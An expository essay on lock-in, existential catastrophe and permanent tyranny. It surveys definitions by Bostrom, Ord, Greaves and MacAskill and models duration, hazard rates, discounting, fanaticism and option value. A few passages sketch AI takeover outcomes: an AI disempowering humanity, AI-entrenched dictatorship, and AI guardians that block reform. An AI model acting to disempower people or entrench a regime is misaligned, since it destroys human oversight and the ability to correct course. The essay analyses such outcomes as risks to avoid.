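# Lock-in and irreversible outcomes: why the permanence of a bad world order is treated as especially catastrophic

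## What lock-in and existential catastrophe mean

In discussions of the long-term future, lock-in is an event after which some feature of the world's long-run future is far less open than before. The usual fear is that a tyranny or a bad set of values might one day cover the whole world and never end. Several philosophers and researchers rank that outcome alongside human extinction, and the economist Bryan Caplan has suggested that it might be worse. Their argument depends on a few terms that they don't all use in the same way.

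The best-known picture of such a future predates these terms and comes from George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), in which an interrogator tells his prisoner to imagine "a boot stamping on a human face— for ever". The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, quotes this line in its entry on dystopia. History has plenty of cruelty, but people outlived the great tyrannies of the past, put some of the culprits on trial and wrote down what had happened. If a tyranny lasted for ever, there would be more suffering, and nobody would come afterwards to do any of this or to put anything right.

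### Catastrophes with survivors

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classifies dangers by how many people they affect and whether the harm is endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it, while a terminal one kills them or cripples them irreversibly. For an individual, death and a lifetime prison sentence are both terminal. An existential risk is a terminal risk for humankind as a whole, one that threatens either to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom says that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible, and could well be terminal for persecuted peoples, but would not be an existential catastrophe because humanity could eventually recover. The same regime would be one if it lasted forever, even if conditions under it never got worse.

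Several of Bostrom's existential disasters leave people alive. In one, a religious or ecological movement takes over the world, uses surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt, and permanently stops technological progress. Bostrom compares this world to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. In another, an intolerant world government decides to realise only a very small part of the good that an advanced civilisation could contain. Bostrom considers these worlds catastrophic because of everything their people will never have, even if those people, like most of Huxley's citizens, are not miserable.

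In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of the rival definitions, treats this as essentially equivalent to the wording Bostrom had reached by 2013. Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity would have no potential left. He classifies existential catastrophes by the outcome they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described survivors of a ruined planet reduced forever to foraging, and "a world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

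Humanity can therefore survive an existential catastrophe. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, an AI disempowers humanity, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves *Homo sapiens* the way people have conserved giant pandas. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists permanent disempowerment alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. In that outcome, humanity loses all meaningful influence over civilisation's course and every realistic means of regaining it, but might still be prosperous.

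*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes a passage in which Ord writes that a dystopia need not be inescapable or last millions of years to be an existential catastrophe. His test is whether entering the regime was a turning point that closed off almost all of humanity's chances of a worthy future. One sign of this is that when the regime ends, humanity is much more likely than before to fall into extinction or collapse rather than recover. If a dystopia ends with all those chances still open, it was "a dark age in our story". So a tyranny of a thousand years might be a dark age, while one of two hundred years might be an existential catastrophe if it lasted until an outside disaster wiped out humanity.

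Greaves presses on the word "potential" with a case called Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch. A totalitarian government takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is a chance of about 1% that somebody overthrows it. If potential means the best future that is still possible, the takeover has destroyed nothing, since the good future remains possible. That can't be right, and Greaves concludes that the definition has to take account of the odds. Her preferred measure is expected value, the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Roughly, an event is an existential catastrophe if

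E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)]

where E is the expected value of the future, "extinction" means that humanity dies out at once and painlessly, and α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% and thinks 50% would also be reasonable. To see how it works, suppose that the future is now worth 100, and that extinction and an unbroken dictatorship are each worth 0. If an overthrow would restore the full 100, the 1% hatch leaves an expected value of 1. The takeover has cost 99 out of 100 and counts as a catastrophe at either threshold.

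That formula does not include time, which Greaves illustrates with a deliberately unrealistic case. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than everyone expected to live after 2200, and keeps them all in unrelieved torment. Then the sadist dies and life returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of expected value matches that of extinction, even though the bad period is short. Greaves is willing to exclude the case by adding a condition of permanence, mainly because the catastrophes people really worry about all depress the whole of the future. But this makes permanence a sign of where the largest losses are likely to be. Anyone who thinks permanence also makes an evil worse in some further way needs a separate argument.

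### Three kinds of dystopia

Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias by whether the people living in them want them. The familiar kind is the enforced dystopia, which a few people want and impose on everyone else, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Ord takes the regimes of Hitler and Stalin as proof that rulers can keep extreme control over their citizens while building an imperial superpower. He doubts that either man had the means to make that control last, and is unsure whether either wanted to rule the whole world.

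An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. The EA Forum entry uses the blogger Scott Alexander's example of a society with two rules. Everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and if anyone breaks either rule, everyone else must unite to kill that person. All the citizens hate the system, but they keep following it because the others would kill the first person to stop. In Ord's own example, as the book-summary service Shortform reports it, competition for the lowest costs leaves most of the world in bleak conditions on extremely low wages.

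Desired dystopias are those that most of their inhabitants would defend. The EA Forum entry illustrates them with an idea of Bostrom's, in which people hand over more and more of their work to digital minds that turn out to feel nothing. The result could be a technologically advanced civilisation in which no one is left for whom anything can go well or badly, even if its inhabitants firmly insist otherwise. Calling a world a desired dystopia requires an outsider to judge that its inhabitants are wrong about it, and how many worlds qualify depends on the outsider's moral theory. For a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, even a world where everyone forever lives as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries might qualify, because so much more was attainable. Many readers will find it strange to call that a dystopia. Enforced dystopias are less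 open to this complaint because their victims also object to them.

Writers usually imagine an enforced dystopia as totalitarian, which is a narrower term than "dictatorial". An authoritarian ruler mainly demands obedience, and people who stay out of politics can often keep their religion, their business and their private opinions, as most people could in the later decades of Franco's Spain. A totalitarian regime tries to remake people's behaviour and beliefs through an official ideology, terror, and control of the economy and the media. Stalin's Soviet Union is the standard example. Stable totalitarianism is a totalitarian order, normally worldwide, that lasts for many centuries or longer.

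A regime can be permanent without being harsh. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), expects that a future world dictator with very advanced technology might not need totalitarian methods, because the dictator could have the population designed to support the regime. The dictator would then have little reason to spy on people, since they would be certain never to rebel. A world can therefore be locked in even if it has no secret police.

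### Defining lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans do) could hold institutions in place for millions of years. It defines lock-in for one feature of the future at a time. A feature is locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards.

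The uncertainty they mean is that of an imagined observer who has watched the histories of millions of civilisations similar to ours, but who still treats things like the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. Another of Greaves's cases, Secret lock-in, shows why such an observer is useful. A dictatorship takes over the world with AI that makes the takeover permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else organises a resistance and rationally goes on hoping, perhaps for the rest of human history. For the observer, the future narrowed on the day of the takeover, whether or not the public ever finds out.

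The values of powerful people, or powerful machines, matter most here. Global value lock-in happens when many different values might still come to guide the powerful before a certain time, but afterwards all of them hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also apply the term to periods that end before civilisation does, provided that they last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the future is. In one of their examples, lock-in ends after a billion years, when humanity's descendants meet aliens.

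This departs from Ord, who had described lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". It is hard to say for whom change would be almost impossible. Suppose a regime builds AI guardians that oppose a certain reform. The guardians control the police and could introduce the reform tomorrow, but they never will. It is unclear whether the reform counts as possible in this case, but it is clearly very unlikely.

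MacAskill also objects that the everyday meaning of "lock-in", a state that society "cannot escape", leaves out rulers who keep the world a certain way indefinitely but could change their minds at any time. He regards these as some of the central cases. He also finds it inadequate to call a society locked in when its present state will probably persist, because a future can be settled in important respects while still changing. In his example, either the United States or China dominates the world after someone builds superintelligent AI. The winner's system of government might later change beyond recognition, but which country won could still matter a great deal, even in the very long run.

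MacAskill thinks the 2023 definition is the best available, but he points out that it is vague, because nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". He prefers a broader concept, persistent path-dependence. An effect counts as persistent path-dependence if it could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is, even the very distant future. Greaves imagines someone helping a stranger across the road, which changes who is later born and so leads, a century later, to a permanent totalitarian takeover. The effect is contingent and lasting, but it fails the last condition because nobody could have foreseen whether it would be good or bad. On this scheme, lock-in is a large amount of predictable path-dependence.

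### Four test cases

A world dictator who might relent is the hardest case for "cannot escape", because the dictator could always end the regime. On the other definitions, the answer depends on the odds. If the chance of relenting is 1%, the case is like Greaves's escape hatch, and it is both a lock-in and an existential catastrophe. If the chance is 50%, the most important feature of the future is still undecided, and it would be odd to speak of lock-in. By the arithmetic used above, half the expected value has gone, which is right at Greaves's more lenient threshold. MacAskill allows that a dictator might give up power or think hard about how to use it, but he still counts the takeover as clearly path-dependent. Dictators tend to want to entrench themselves, and they never have to hear an opposing argument. His view seems right, and it means that a takeover can do lasting damage to humanity's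 prospects well before anyone could call it permanent.

MacAskill uses a cycle of boom and bust to show the problem with defining lock-in as an unchanging state. A civilisation that grows, crashes and grows again for a million years is never in one condition for long. But if it once had a fair chance of escaping the cycle and has now lost that chance, its long-run future has narrowed as much as any dictatorship's. The 2023 definition covers this case because the cycle itself is the feature that is locked in. Whether the cycle is also a catastrophe depends on what life is like during it and how much better things might have been.

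Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give extinction as their first example of a lock-in event, but it settles less than people tend to assume. Human extinction makes it practically certain that there will be no humans, but leaves open whether anyone else will take their place. MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation on Earth at more than half, if humans died out and most other mammals did not. If no other species rebuilt it, he thinks it about as likely as not that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos. On those guesses, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that the region stays empty.

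The remaining case is a constitution that nobody wants to amend. The citizens could change it by a vote next week, so again "cannot escape" does not apply. If its adoption was once in doubt and its survival is now close to certain, it is a lock-in by the 2023 definition, and possibly a welcome one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that people might want to enshrine some basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to keep worse values from getting locked in later. They also acknowledge a weakness in their definition, which is that it does not distinguish a society that rashly fixed its first guess in place from one that has reflected at length and remains willing to change its mind but is unlikely to do so. An amendment could be just as unlikely in a population whose rulers had designed it to approve of the constitution. Judging whether the constitution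 is a disaster therefore requires knowing what is in it and why nobody objects.

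## How duration changes the size of the harm

Once it is clear that a locked-in world would be bad, the simplest way to measure the damage is to put a value on each year of it and add up the years. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, does this for the whole human future. He draws a curve whose height at any time is the value that humanity produces per year, and he takes the area under the curve as the value of the future. If the average height is v and the future lasts T years, then

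total value = v × T

and a future that is a thousand times as long, but otherwise the same, is worth a thousand times as much. The rule also works below zero. A regime that makes the world worse by 20 units a year does 1,000 units of harm in 50 years and 20 million in a million years. Nobody has to suffer more intensely, or for longer than one lifetime, for the total to grow this way. The extra harm consists of extra victims.

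This requires that value can be added up and that each portion of it belongs to a particular time. Many moral theories meet both conditions, but a theory that ranks histories by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives does not. On that theory, the first million years of a populous tyranny might lower the average almost to the tyranny's own level, and a second million would hardly change it. Ord also accepts that his curve leaves out any part of morality that isn't about value, such as personal freedoms or rules that nobody may break. Much of what people hate about tyranny may belong to that part, and it isn't obvious that violations of rights add up over the centuries as suffering does.

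The curve helps to distinguish a setback from a permanent loss. Suppose that humanity now produces 10 units a year and will eventually reach a plateau of 100. A regime freezes progress for 50 years, and then progress resumes where it stopped. If something external, such as the ageing of the sun, fixes the date of humanity's end, the freeze adds 50 years at 10 units and removes 50 years at 100. The loss is 4,500 units, whether humanity has a million years left or a billion. Now suppose that a regime instead makes every later year 1% worse. In a future of a million years that averages 100 units a year, the loss is a million units, over 200 times as much as from the freeze. Ord warns that few changes are permanent in this sense, since someone else would often have made the same improvement, or repaired the same damage, a little later.

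### Two baselines

How much harm a bad regime does per year depends on the baseline. One baseline is the future humanity could otherwise have had, and the harm is then the shortfall from that future. The other is zero, the value of an empty world or of one where the good exactly balances the bad.

Suppose that a good future is worth 100 a year. A mediocre permanent world, whose people live decently but achieve far less than they might have, is worth 10. That is 90 a year less than the good future, but each year still adds something good. A harsh tyranny, in which most people don't have lives worth living (lives with more good than bad for the person who lives them), is worth −20 a year, which is 120 less than the good future and 20 below zero. If both worlds last equally long, the mediocre one is three-quarters as bad as the tyranny when harm is measured from the good future, but it does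 no harm when harm is measured from zero. People who find the three-quarters figure absurd are probably measuring from zero.

The size of the shortfall also depends on whether "the future that could have been" means the best future or the expected one. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. MacAskill thinks humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving this century, but he expects a surviving future to have less than 10% of the best one's value. If the best feasible future is worth 100, a permanent world worth 5 falls short of it by 95, but falls short of the expected future by only about 5. Greaves's test for existential catastrophe uses expected value, so it would count only the smaller loss.

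Measuring from zero avoids this problem, but the result depends heavily on how one weighs suffering against happiness. In a footnote on draft work, MacAskill estimates that, given uncertainty about which moral theory is right, bads like suffering should get about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods like happiness. That weighting would put many more worlds below zero. Whichever baseline one chooses, one still has to multiply the yearly figure by the number of years.

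### Expected duration

Nobody knows in advance how long a regime will last, so the calculation uses its expected duration, the average of all the possible lengths weighted by their probabilities. Let h be the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the regime ends, given that it has lasted so far. If h stays constant, the regime survives t years with probability (1 − h)^t. Adding up those probabilities gives the expected number of years:

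1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … = 1/h

A regime with a constant 2% chance of ending each year lasts 50 years on average. At 0.1% the average is 1,000 years, and at one in a million it is a million years. The chance of lasting at least 1,000 years is about one in 600 million at the 2% rate, 37% at 0.1%, and 99.9% at one in a million. Real regimes may become more or less stable as they age, so a constant rate is only a first approximation.

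Small improvements in stability extend a regime's expected duration most when the regime is already stable. Lowering the annual hazard rate from 2% to 0.1% adds 950 expected years. Lowering it from 0.1% to one in a million is a much smaller change in percentage points, but it adds 999,000 expected years.

Even a regime that nobody could overthrow would end when civilisation did. If e is the yearly chance of that happening, the expected duration becomes

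1/(h + e)

which can never exceed 1/e, however secure the regime is. So "eternity" has a ceiling. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, cites estimates of the risk of human extinction and similar disasters. The most pessimistic that he knows of comes from the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave humanity an even chance of surviving the century. That is about 0.7% a year, and most other estimates imply at least 0.01%. If such rates continued, an invincible regime could expect to last about 145 years on Rees's figure and 10,000 years on a rate of 0.01%. Reaching a million years would require a far safer world than today's, though the regime itself might help to make it safer, for instance by ending wars between states.

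If the harm is measured as a shortfall, it can continue after the regime ends. If civilisation ends under a tyranny because of a disaster that a freer society would have prevented, the harm also includes all the good years that would have followed.

### When nobody knows the hazard rate

Suppose that a new world regime has a 90% chance of being the ordinary kind, with a hazard rate of 2%, and a 10% chance of being extremely stable, with a rate of one in a million. Leaving aside the end of civilisation, its expected duration is

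0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,045 years

The likely case contributes 45 of those years and the unlikely case contributes the rest. Averaging the hazard rates first would be a mistake, because it hides the unlikely case, which matters most. The average rate is about 1.8% a year, which implies a duration of only 56 years.

Tarsney notes that when the rate is unknown, survival is evidence that it is low, so the lowest possible rate matters more and more in later years. In this example, if the regime is still standing after 200 years, the chance that it is the extremely stable kind has risen from 10% to about 86%.

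With the ceiling included, a 0.1% annual chance that civilisation ends (e = 0.001) cuts the expected duration from 100,045 years to about 143. The stable case still accounts for most of that total, but no longer nearly all of it. Nobody knows the right value of e either. If there is an independent 10% chance that e is also one in a million, the expected duration rises back above 5,000 years. An argument for the overwhelming importance of permanent tyranny therefore needs some real chance both that the regime is very stable and that civilisation under it is very safe.

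### Events that cancel the difference

Someone deciding whether to prevent a tyranny needs a slightly different quantity, which is how long prevention would keep making a difference. Tarsney models this to test longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future. In his model, people try to put the world into a lasting state other than the one it would otherwise have entered. An "exogenous nullifying event" is any later event that makes it irrelevant which of the two states the world was in.

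For a tyranny there are several such events. Rebels might have overthrown it anyway. If the world stays free, another group might later impose a similar tyranny. Or civilisation might end. If events like these occur at a combined rate of r per year, the chance that the original success still matters after t years is exp(−rt), which shrinks in the same way as a discounted sum of money. When value per year is constant and the time available is very long, the expected gain from an attempt is roughly

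p × d × 1/r

where p is the amount by which the attempt raises the chance of the better state, and d is the difference in value per year between the two states.

Suppose that each year a tyranny has a one-in-a-million chance of ending and civilisation has a one-in-a-million chance of being destroyed. If a free world would otherwise stay free, preventing the tyranny gains half a million years of freedom on average. But if a free world has a 0.1% chance each year of falling to some other permanent tyranny, the average gain is only about 1,000 years. Preventing one tyranny is therefore worth much more if the world can also resist later ones.

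Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which he credits with 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the risk of extinction. He uses a deliberately pessimistic value of p, 2 in 100 trillion, which assumes that all of humanity's labour over the next thousand years could raise the chance of survival by only one percentage point and that $1 million buys a proportionate share of that labour. If humanity stays in the solar system and the value it produces remains constant, reducing extinction risk does more good only when r is below about 1.2 in 100 million a year. Even with r at zero, it does only six times as much good as public health, because Tarsney stops counting after 500 million years, when the Earth may become uninhabitable. If humanity instead spreads through space, so that later years are worth vastly more, the threshold rises to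 about 1.35 in 10,000 a year.

These thresholds depend heavily on the pessimistic inputs. If p is one in 10 billion and a future civilisation produces a hundred times as much value in the solar system as today's does, reducing extinction risk is the better option at any r below about 0.6% a year, even without space settlement.

The model also bears on how lock-in compares with extinction. Tarsney suspects that r, the rate at which later events cancel an intervention's effect, is higher for reforms of institutions and values than for preventing extinction, because later people can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if the first attempt fails. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, replies that constant change in the past doesn't guarantee that change will continue, just as a roulette ball moves wildly before it settles into a slot. He also points out that another species or aliens might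 replace humanity, which means that r is above zero for extinction too.

Both could be right, since most reforms may fade while a few events fix the future. For a true lock-in, r is tiny by definition, but recognising a lock-in beforehand is difficult. Tarsney raises the possibility that some institutions or values get locked in after a certain point, and that people could influence them before then but understand too little about how societies work to know which ones they are.

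### Small chances of vast harms

Hardly anyone would ignore a 10% chance of a million-year tyranny. But multiplying probability by duration can also give great weight to very unlikely outcomes. A one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion-year tyranny amounts to 1,000 expected years of tyranny, far more than a 50-year tyranny that is certain to happen. Many people think something has gone wrong when such remote possibilities dominate a decision.

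Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that tiny probabilities of enormous value may dominate a decision. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) defines it as the claim that, for any probability above zero and any finite amount of value, there is some larger amount such that a chance of getting it at that probability is better than getting the smaller amount for certain. His main example is a donor with $2,000, who could either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future, by running minds on an exotic form of matter. Maximising expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100 and the alternative is to save a billion people.

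One common way to avoid this conclusion is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. Another is to cap how much any outcome can count, so that past some point a longer tyranny counts as hardly any worse.

Wilkinson defends fanaticism partly by questioning the intuition against it, since people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. He also argues that it seems reasonable to accept a slightly lower chance of success for a much larger prize, but that enough of these trades lead from a sure benefit to a tiny chance of an enormous one. It is hard to say which trade should have been refused. The alternatives to fanaticism also have strange implications. If extra value counts for less when the world already contains a lot of it, whether to take a gamble today may depend on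 how well life went in ancient Egypt.

Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, thinks that people can keep giving little weight to tiny probabilities. He argues that some of the arguments for fanaticism work only against the less plausible versions of moderation, and that the more general difficulties also apply to fanaticism. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes a middle position. He holds that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite.

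A test from Tarsney's earlier paper helps show when the dispute matters. It removes the best and worst outcomes of each option, starting with the most extreme, and measures how much probability must be removed before the recommendation changes. If preventing a stable tyranny is the better option only because of outcomes with a combined chance of 10%, the choice is an ordinary risky one. But a single donor might change the chance of such a tyranny by only one in a billion, and the recommendation could then depend on outcomes with a far smaller combined chance. For extinction risk, Tarsney suggests that this chance might be as small as one in a billion billion on some assumptions and larger than one in 100 million on others. The fanaticism objection therefore seems much weaker against a government that could substantially reduce the risk of permanent tyranny than against an individual with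 a tiny chance of making a difference.

### Discounting future welfare

In the calculations so far, a year of suffering has the same weight whenever it occurs. Economists usually give later costs and benefits less weight. If each year counts for a fraction d less than the year before, where d is the discount rate, a regime with hazard rate h has an effective duration of about 1/(h + d). The discount rate enters the formula in the same way as the chance that civilisation ends. The table compares a regime with a hazard rate of 2% to one with a hazard rate of one in a million, leaving out other causes of collapse.

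| Discount rate per year | Effective years, h = 2% | Effective years, h = one in a million | How many times as bad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 50 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.01% | 50 | 9,901 | 199 |
| 0.1% | 48 | 999 | 21 |
| 1% | 33 | 100 | 3 |

At a discount rate of 1% a year, a nearly permanent tyranny is only about three times as bad as one expected to last 50 years. Anyone who accepts that rate has little reason, based on duration alone, to treat permanence as especially catastrophic.

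Whether to accept this discounting depends on the reason for it. Ord agrees that there are good reasons to discount money, since people can invest what they receive early, and later generations will probably be richer and so gain less from each extra dollar. But these reasons don't apply to welfare itself. The argument about wealth may not even apply to money in a permanent tyranny, where later generations might be no richer.

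Another argument for discounting appeals to impatience, since many people would rather have one treat now than two later. Ord replies that this may sometimes be weakness of will rather than a considered preference. He also cites evidence from Shane Frederick that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, such as future generations. He sides with most moral philosophers, and with economists including Arthur Pigou and Frank Ramsey, in rejecting a discount for time alone. A discount of 1% a year would imply, implausibly, that torturing one person today is as bad as torturing about 145 people 500 years from now.

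Some people think we have special obligations to those alive today. That may justify giving present people extra weight, but it wouldn't explain why someone born in 3000 should count for much less than someone born in 2500, when both are strangers to us.

Risk is a better reason to give less weight to the far future, because there may be nobody alive to suffer or benefit. But if the chance that civilisation ends is already included, adding a discount for the same risk would count it twice. Ord prefers to model the risk directly, because it can change over time and people's choices can affect it.

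The economist Tjalling Koopmans suggested that without discounting, the value of an endless future becomes an infinite sum, which can't be used to compare policies. Ord avoids the problem by considering only finite futures and asking how the results change as they get longer. He also points out that discounting at a constant rate doesn't always help, because value might grow as fast as the discount shrinks it. A more practical worry is that, without discounting, unreliable guesses about the distant future can determine the result. Ord acknowledges this, but thinks heavy discounting is the wrong remedy for anyone studying the distant future. It seems better to reflect the unreliability in the estimates of h, e and r, where people can argue about the evidence, than to give future victims less weight.

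### If eternity is literally infinite

The formula 1/(h + e) gives no finite answer if both rates are zero. Physics may make that very unlikely, but any positive probability of it makes the expected duration infinite, and no finite consideration can then outweigh that possibility. The totals also stop being useful for comparing outcomes, because a mild tyranny and a savage one both add up to minus infinity if they last forever.

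Most theories of infinite value accept a partial solution to the problem of comparing infinite totals, which Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) describe in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*. The solution is to compare two futures place by place, or person by person, and add up the differences. If one endless future has a value of 2 at every point where another has 1, the first is better, even though both totals are infinite. When an action can affect only a finite part of an infinite universe, the differences everywhere else are zero, so ordinary finite reasoning still works.

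The repair can fail if the comparison goes person by person. If nobody who lives under the mild tyranny would also exist under the savage one, the sum contains infinitely many positive and infinitely many negative terms, so it has no definite value and the method can't rank the savage tyranny as worse. Comparing points in space and time instead would rank it as worse. But Tarsney and Wilkinson find that every known approach has some counterintuitive results, and they regard choices with infinite predictable effects as an unsolved problem. Allowing or preventing a tyranny that really lasted for ever would be one of those choices.

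## What is lost when mistakes cannot be corrected

The calculations of harm so far assumed that everyone knows how bad a regime is. On that assumption, irreversibility adds no harm beyond the harm from the regime's duration. If a tyranny lasts a million years because nobody can overthrow it, the total harm already includes all those years, and a further penalty for irreversibility would count them twice.

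Irreversibility matters in its own right when people don't know whether an arrangement is good. Two countries might adopt the same constitution and keep it for a thousand years, one because its founders made amendment impossible and the other because each generation reviews it and decides to keep it. If the constitution is good, the two histories may be equally good. But the first country took a much larger risk, because its founders couldn't be sure the constitution was good. The second country could have corrected a serious mistake after thirty years, while the first would have had to live with it for the full thousand.

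### The value of waiting to learn

Economists worked out the size of this risk by studying decisions about developing wild land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Claude Henry's work from the same year study choices that people can delay but not undo. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still build on it next year, but it can't restore the wilderness after building.

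Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, explain the idea with a model that has two periods. A planner decides whether to develop a piece of land now and, if it is still wild, decides again later. The planner knows the benefits for the first period but not for the second. Let P be the later benefit of preserved land, D the later benefit of developed land, and E the average over everything that might turn out to be true. If the planner preserves the land and learns nothing in the meantime, the best that the second period can offer is the larger of two averages:

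max(E[P], E[D])

If the planner will know the truth by then, they can pick the better use in every case, and can expect

E[max(P, D)]

Option value is the second quantity minus the first. It is never negative, because a planner can always ignore new information, and it is zero if nothing the planner might learn would change the decision. When it is positive, even a planner who doesn't dislike risk and cares only about the average outcome should be willing to give up something to keep the choice open.

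Fisher and Hanemann's example is a perennial wild relative of corn found in remote mountains in Jalisco, Mexico. Developing the site would have destroyed the plant's potential benefit. Using partly invented figures, they assume a 25% chance that preserving the land brings any later benefit and a 90% chance that developing it does. Although the expected later benefits are about $0.76 billion for preservation and $3.1 billion for development, preservation has an option value of $328 million, because the planner can develop the land later if the corn proves to have no value. The planner should therefore wait unless developing at once brings in at least $328 million more in the first period.

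The same reasoning applies to constitutions. Suppose that one of two constitutions, A and B, is right and worth 100, that the other is worth 0, and that people can never change whichever one they adopt. They are 60% sure of A. Fixing A now is worth

0.6 × 100 = 60

Waiting costs 10, perhaps because people have to live under makeshift rules in the meantime, but debate and experience raise their chance of choosing rightly to 90%. Waiting is then worth

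0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80

If waiting teaches them nothing, it is worth only 60 − 10 = 50, and they should fix A now.

The option value in this example is 30, the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it. The net gain from waiting is 20. Economists have used the term "option value" for both. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning, which many economists call "quasi-option value", from the net value of postponement, which is what "option value" usually means in investment theory. The OECD points out in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

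If waiting loses 10 units of value, it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of choosing correctly from 60% to more than 70%. People who are already 95% sure that A is right could gain at most 5 units by waiting, so they should make it permanent at once. The case for making a choice permanent therefore often depends on how confident people can reasonably be that it is right.

### Moral mistakes that nobody has noticed

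MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think that people should be much less confident about their values than they usually are. They argue that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived during a moral catastrophe. Societies kept slaves, subjugated women, punished criminals with great cruelty and ranked people by birth. They did so because of their moral beliefs, not because they were short of resources, and often even the victims didn't see that it was wrong. If one of those societies had made its values permanent, its people would probably have kept slavery and continued to think it was right.

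*The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) gives two reasons to think that our own society is making mistakes of this kind. The first is that most other societies have committed serious wrongs without knowing it. Williams points out that the Romans crucified people and kept slaves, yet congratulated themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. The second reason is that our practices could be horribly wrong in many different ways, so we are likely to be making some mistake even if each particular one is unlikely. For example, if there are twenty independent possible wrongs and each has a 5% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is about 64%.

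MacAskill and Moorhouse's leading candidate for a serious moral mistake today is the treatment of farmed animals, tens of billions of which live in misery every year. They think this suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. They also note that opponents of abortion see more than 70 million wrongful deaths a year, and that people who give equal weight to foreigners see millions of children dying of easily prevented diseases. These positions can't all be right, but on almost any of them, people today are making at least one terrible mistake. Fixing values today would very probably make some such mistake permanent.

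In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill recommends pushing for open-minded and exploratory values if lock-in is going to happen anyway, but thinks it would be even better to remove the risk of lock-in altogether (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). His ideal is a "long reflection", in which humanity is safe from calamity and can debate what a good society would be (excerpted in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*). He thinks this would be worth spending many centuries on. In terms of the constitution example, he believes that our present chance of choosing rightly is low and that waiting could raise it a great deal.

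Later values may, however, be worse. Stein's review, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, reports the book's view that later generations will probably have more insight than we do. If they have less, waiting does harm. For example, if the people who eventually choose the constitution have only a 50% chance of choosing rightly, waiting is worth 40 and locking in A now is worth 60.

The result that option value is never negative assumes that the later chooser has the same aims as the earlier one and knows more. But a later generation may have learned something, or it may just want different things. The earlier generation has good reason to make sacrifices so that later people can act on what they learn, but not so that they can pursue different aims.

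MacAskill and Moorhouse supply much of the case for pessimism themselves when they ask whether future people will converge on the right values. People today believe that values have improved, but they are judging by today's values, so the past was always likely to look worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Douglas Hofstadter's picture of friends spread out along a beach at sunset, each of whom sees the line of light on the water pointing straight at them. Liberal values may have spread partly by accident, and might not have spread if Germany had won the Second World War. Or they may have spread because they suited industrial economies, in which case they could fade once human labour loses its economic value. Some things have also got worse. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put its toll in 2025 at over 70 billion land animals. Farmed animals can't organise and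 protest, as the victims did in many past reforms.

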